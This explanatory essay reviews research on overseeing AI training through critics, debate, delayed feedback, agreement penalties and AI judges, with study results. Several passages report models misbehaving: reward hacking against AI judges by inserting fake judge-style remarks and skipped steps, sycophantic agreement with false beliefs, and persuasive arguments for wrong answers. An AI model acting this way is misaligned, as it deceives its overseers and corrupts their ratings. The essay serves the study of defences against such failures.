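An AI critic lists possible problems in an output, so the rater can check specific claims instead of searching for errors unaided. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases people found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference may overstate the benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that the critic had already flagged.

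The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. But McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved ratings would produce a better model. They point out that critics might introduce consistent biases, in which case training would favour errors that the critic and the rater both miss.

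*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured false approvals directly, though with AI judges. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic lowered the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its false rejection rate. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This rule is tentative because it is based on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

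### Debate and the single adviser

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Each has an incentive to point out errors in the other's case that the judge would miss. Researchers usually compare this with a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The single adviser resembles a harsh version of preference training, since the judge hears only from the model that is rewarded for approval. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models that argued unopposed for one side were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure, but had less success with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth.

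*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The debaters and advisers could read the story, but the judges saw only the passages quoted from it, and a program marked the quotations it had verified.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
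|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The team also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, as the selection argument predicts, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the extra persuasiveness than its opponent did.

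In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself. This raised an AI judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade brought no such gain. Most of debate's advantage over the single adviser disappeared when the judge could read arguments from two advisers, one for each answer, who never replied to each other. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttals.

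In both of these studies the judges could not see the story, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing out quotations. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text from their judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still far from reliable, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

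*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that debate can improve training. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to exploit the judge. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. With training on the correct answers, it reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

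Debate can also create a new way to mislead the judge. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which swayed the judge whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they acknowledge that this leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also wait until they know how things turned out. In the method Liang and colleagues used for their second shopping assistant, a simulated customer makes a decision, a model works out what happens next, and the customer then rates the assistant. The assistant cannot influence the simulated outcome by raising the customer's hopes, so it gains nothing from exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said.

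Shoppers regretted far fewer purchases with the assistant trained on later ratings than with the one trained on immediate ratings. It also did better on a standard test of false statements unrelated to shopping, scoring 0.50 on average, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

The method works only if the consequences reveal the error. A buyer soon finds out that a television lacks an 8K screen, but a security flaw in a program may go unnoticed for years. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so such feedback would not penalise an assistant for talking someone out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail when an answer has complicated, long-term effects.

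### A penalty for agreement

If developers know which kind of error raters favour, they can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues propose such a penalty for answers that agree with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

Here A is 1 if an output agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. As in their theorem about which behaviours training makes more common, β is the optimization pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without the behaviour. The penalty cancels exactly the advantage that training would otherwise give to agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original level.

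The same formula applies to hidden errors in the worked example. Hidden errors have an average weight of 0.8, and other outputs have an average weight of 0.633. A penalty of log(0.8/0.633), or about 0.23, therefore keeps hidden errors at 10% of outputs after one round of selection, instead of letting them rise to 12.3%. But training still removes most visible errors, so hidden errors become a larger share of the errors that remain, and the false approval rate rises from 27.5% to 57.5%, almost as much as without the penalty.

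Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they point to an earlier experiment on a similar one. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted its score from the reward. They had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward, but less with the penalty.

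The main difficulty with penalizing a model for agreeing with users' false beliefs is detecting that agreement. The model may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, such as omitting facts that contradict the user. The developer also has to know which of the user's beliefs are false, because a penalty for all agreement would punish the model for agreeing when the user is right. Finally, developers can't write a penalty for a kind of error they haven't noticed yet.

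### Tests, proofs and AI judges

Developers can avoid human blind spots by training on automatic checks instead of human ratings. The selection argument still applies, because any imperfect check lets some errors through, and training then favours those errors. If a program passes all its tests, the remaining bugs are ones the tests don't cover. A user might notice some of these at once, such as a button with the wrong label, and never notice others. A proof checker is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The main remaining risk is that the model proves a formal statement that doesn't express what the mathematician meant. Shapira and colleagues treat any bias in rewards from such checks as a fault in how the developer specified the check.

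AI judges can be easier to fool than people. When Kenton and colleagues trained their model without a critic, it began adding comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's remarks. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and described problems as flawed. People would probably notice the fake remarks immediately, but they might well accept an unjustified step in a difficult proof. AI judges and people are therefore fooled by only some of the same things.

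During this training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The team kept the judge unchanged throughout, so the change must have come from the solutions it was reading, not from the fatigue or complacency we would assume in a human supervisor.

AI judges may also inherit human weaknesses, since developers often train them on human preferences. Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as their judge. Before they adjusted it, it agreed with the single adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right in only half the cases.

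#### How much training still uses human ratings?

Human ratings remain part of training, but we can't reliably estimate their share. In 2025 Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind called human feedback critical for aligning AI systems, but noted that developers increasingly use AI raters. OpenAI's account of its 2025 GPT-4o update describes users' clicks as one signal among several. In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues wrote that training for tasks that are hard to check, such as creative writing and designing experiments, relies substantially on human experts, AI ratings or both. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that automatic checks cover only a limited subset of realistic language tasks, so developers still need human preferences for the rest.

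Mitchell and colleagues describe an economic shift towards feedback from AI. In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues wrote that training on AI judges could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers, which implies that this method was not yet clearly dominant. Human blind spots probably now have less influence on how models learn maths and programming than on how they learn to give advice or write essays. Even there, those blind spots may act indirectly, through AI judges that learned from people.

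### Keeping some evaluators out of training

Kenton and colleagues could see that their model was exploiting the judge because they had the correct answers and did not use them in that training. This is a reason to keep some evaluators and tests out of training altogether, so that they can measure hidden errors without influencing which ones the model learns to make. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that developers should use approval in training only if they also audit it against independent measures of oversight.

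The separate evaluators must also know more than the raters, or at least different things. Khan and colleagues found that their results held for AI judges whose preferences had not been used to make the arguments more persuasive. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a new panel of similar people may likewise miss the same errors as the raters. Programmers with a full set of tests, or experts with several days to check each answer, would be more useful, though a developer could afford them only for a small sample.

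A serious objection is that developers act on the results. Suppose a panel that catches 90% of visible errors and 20% of hidden ones compares two versions of a model.

| | Visible errors per 100 outputs | Hidden errors per 100 outputs | All errors | Errors the panel reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8.0 |
| Version B | 3 | 10 | 13 | 4.7 |

The developer releases version B, which looks much better but makes more mistakes. The panel took no part in training, but its blind spot still affects which model reaches the public. OpenAI made a similar choice when it trusted trial users over expert testers on the GPT-4o update.

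Choosing between versions based on a panel's evaluations usually puts much less pressure on a model than training does. A choice among 16 versions carries at most as much information as four yes-or-no answers, far less than training gets from its scores. But the pressure builds up if developers test hundreds of versions, or change the reward after every result until the panel stops complaining. They can limit this by replacing the panel regularly and by saving one evaluation until after they have chosen a version. If that evaluation goes badly, they should fix the model, but they will then need new evaluators or new questions to find out whether the fix worked.
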